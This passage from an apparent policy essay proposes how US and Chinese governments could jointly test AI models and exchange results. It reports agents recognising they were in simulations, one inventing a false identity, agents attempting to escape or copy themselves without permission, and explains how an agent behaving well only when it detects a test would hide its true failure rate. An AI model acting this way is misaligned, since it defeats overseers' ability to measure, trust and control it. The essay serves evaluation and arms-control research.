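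A fingerprint can't prove that the file is the country's best model. A government could submit last year's model, or one trained to pass the tests. This is probably the most serious weakness of the exercise, because the most alarming model may be secret.

The model being tested could also distort the result. In the third network exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven English-language cases in which agents seemed aware that they were in a simulation. One agent invented a false identity for an official application and then described this as a simulation. It may have been more willing to misbehave because it thought nothing was real. A more cautious agent might instead behave well until it believed nobody was testing it. If such an agent recognised nine tests in ten and behaved perfectly in those, a real failure rate of 10% would be measured as 1%.

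The testers can make their simulated tools more realistic and report how often an agent's working notes mention a test. An agent may recognize a test without mentioning it in its notes, so both governments would need to treat a low failure rate as inconclusive. Until they exchanged results, each government would learn little about what the other believed, except that it had considered the exercise worthwhile.

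### Exchanging the results

Reporting results on a fixed form would limit what each side reveals. The form could list the number of runs, attempted escapes and times an agent mentioned being in a test. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras but limited the cameras' resolution.

The form would leave out how a successful agent got past the security, because a rival might copy the method. The omission would make the results less informative, since one skilful attempt may be more worrying than 50 clumsy ones. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's safety institute has argued for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. A rival government could use the same rule to hide an embarrassing result.

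Both sides should also agree on who scores the runs. Seah and colleagues found that AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were usually too lenient, but for Mandarin they were stricter than people. Chinese officials could reasonably object if an AI judge scored both countries' models. Human scorers from the two countries could practise on the open models first.

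The two delegations could exchange encrypted results, then release the keys in the same room. Neither could adjust its figures after seeing the other's, and each would know that the other had received its results.

A government would learn the most about its rival's beliefs if the rival reported a bad result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of governments that fear losing control would admit to serious failures in their own models, but only 10% of those that don't. An admission would then raise the estimated probability that the rival fears losing control from 50% to 80%, above the 2/3 needed for restraint in the coordination game. But a country that was behind might invent failures to frighten the leading country into slowing down. The best protection against this is to report failures that the other side can reproduce on its own models. For example, if China reported that an agent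 had tried to escape, and American scientists saw their own agent make the same attempt, they would not need to trust the Chinese report.

### Briefing the leaders and publishing one text

American and Chinese scientists may now share a fear of losing control of AI that their governments do not. One scientist from each country could jointly brief each leader on the findings of a joint test, using the same slides. Each government would know that the other's leader had heard the findings, and its own scientist could report what questions that leader asked. A leader could still pretend to be worried, and his advisers could tell him the next day that the test meant nothing. A small meeting would probably work better than a ceremony, given how badly Kosygin took McNamara's lecture at the Glassboro summit.

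Both leaders would be taking a large political risk by this stage. Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. His opponents or his own supporters could say that he had let Beijing see the weaknesses of American models. Xi would face less public criticism, but his officials might hesitate to bring him a result that embarrassed a leading Chinese company. Both leaders would find it easier to accept a bad result if the other country's models had failed too.

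For that reason the published text might leave out the models' names, as the network did when it called its models A to F. It could be just two sentences: "Both governments ran the same test. Some models from each country tried to copy themselves without permission." Scientists from both sides would need to check the English and Chinese versions, including the numbers and the term for AI. The two governments would learn nothing new about the danger from the text, but it would become common knowledge that both had accepted the finding.

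Either government could still block publication after seeing the results, and would be most tempted to do so if they were bad. The two could reduce this risk by announcing a publication date before the first test. If nothing was published by that date, outsiders would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the models had done badly in the tests or the governments had failed to agree.
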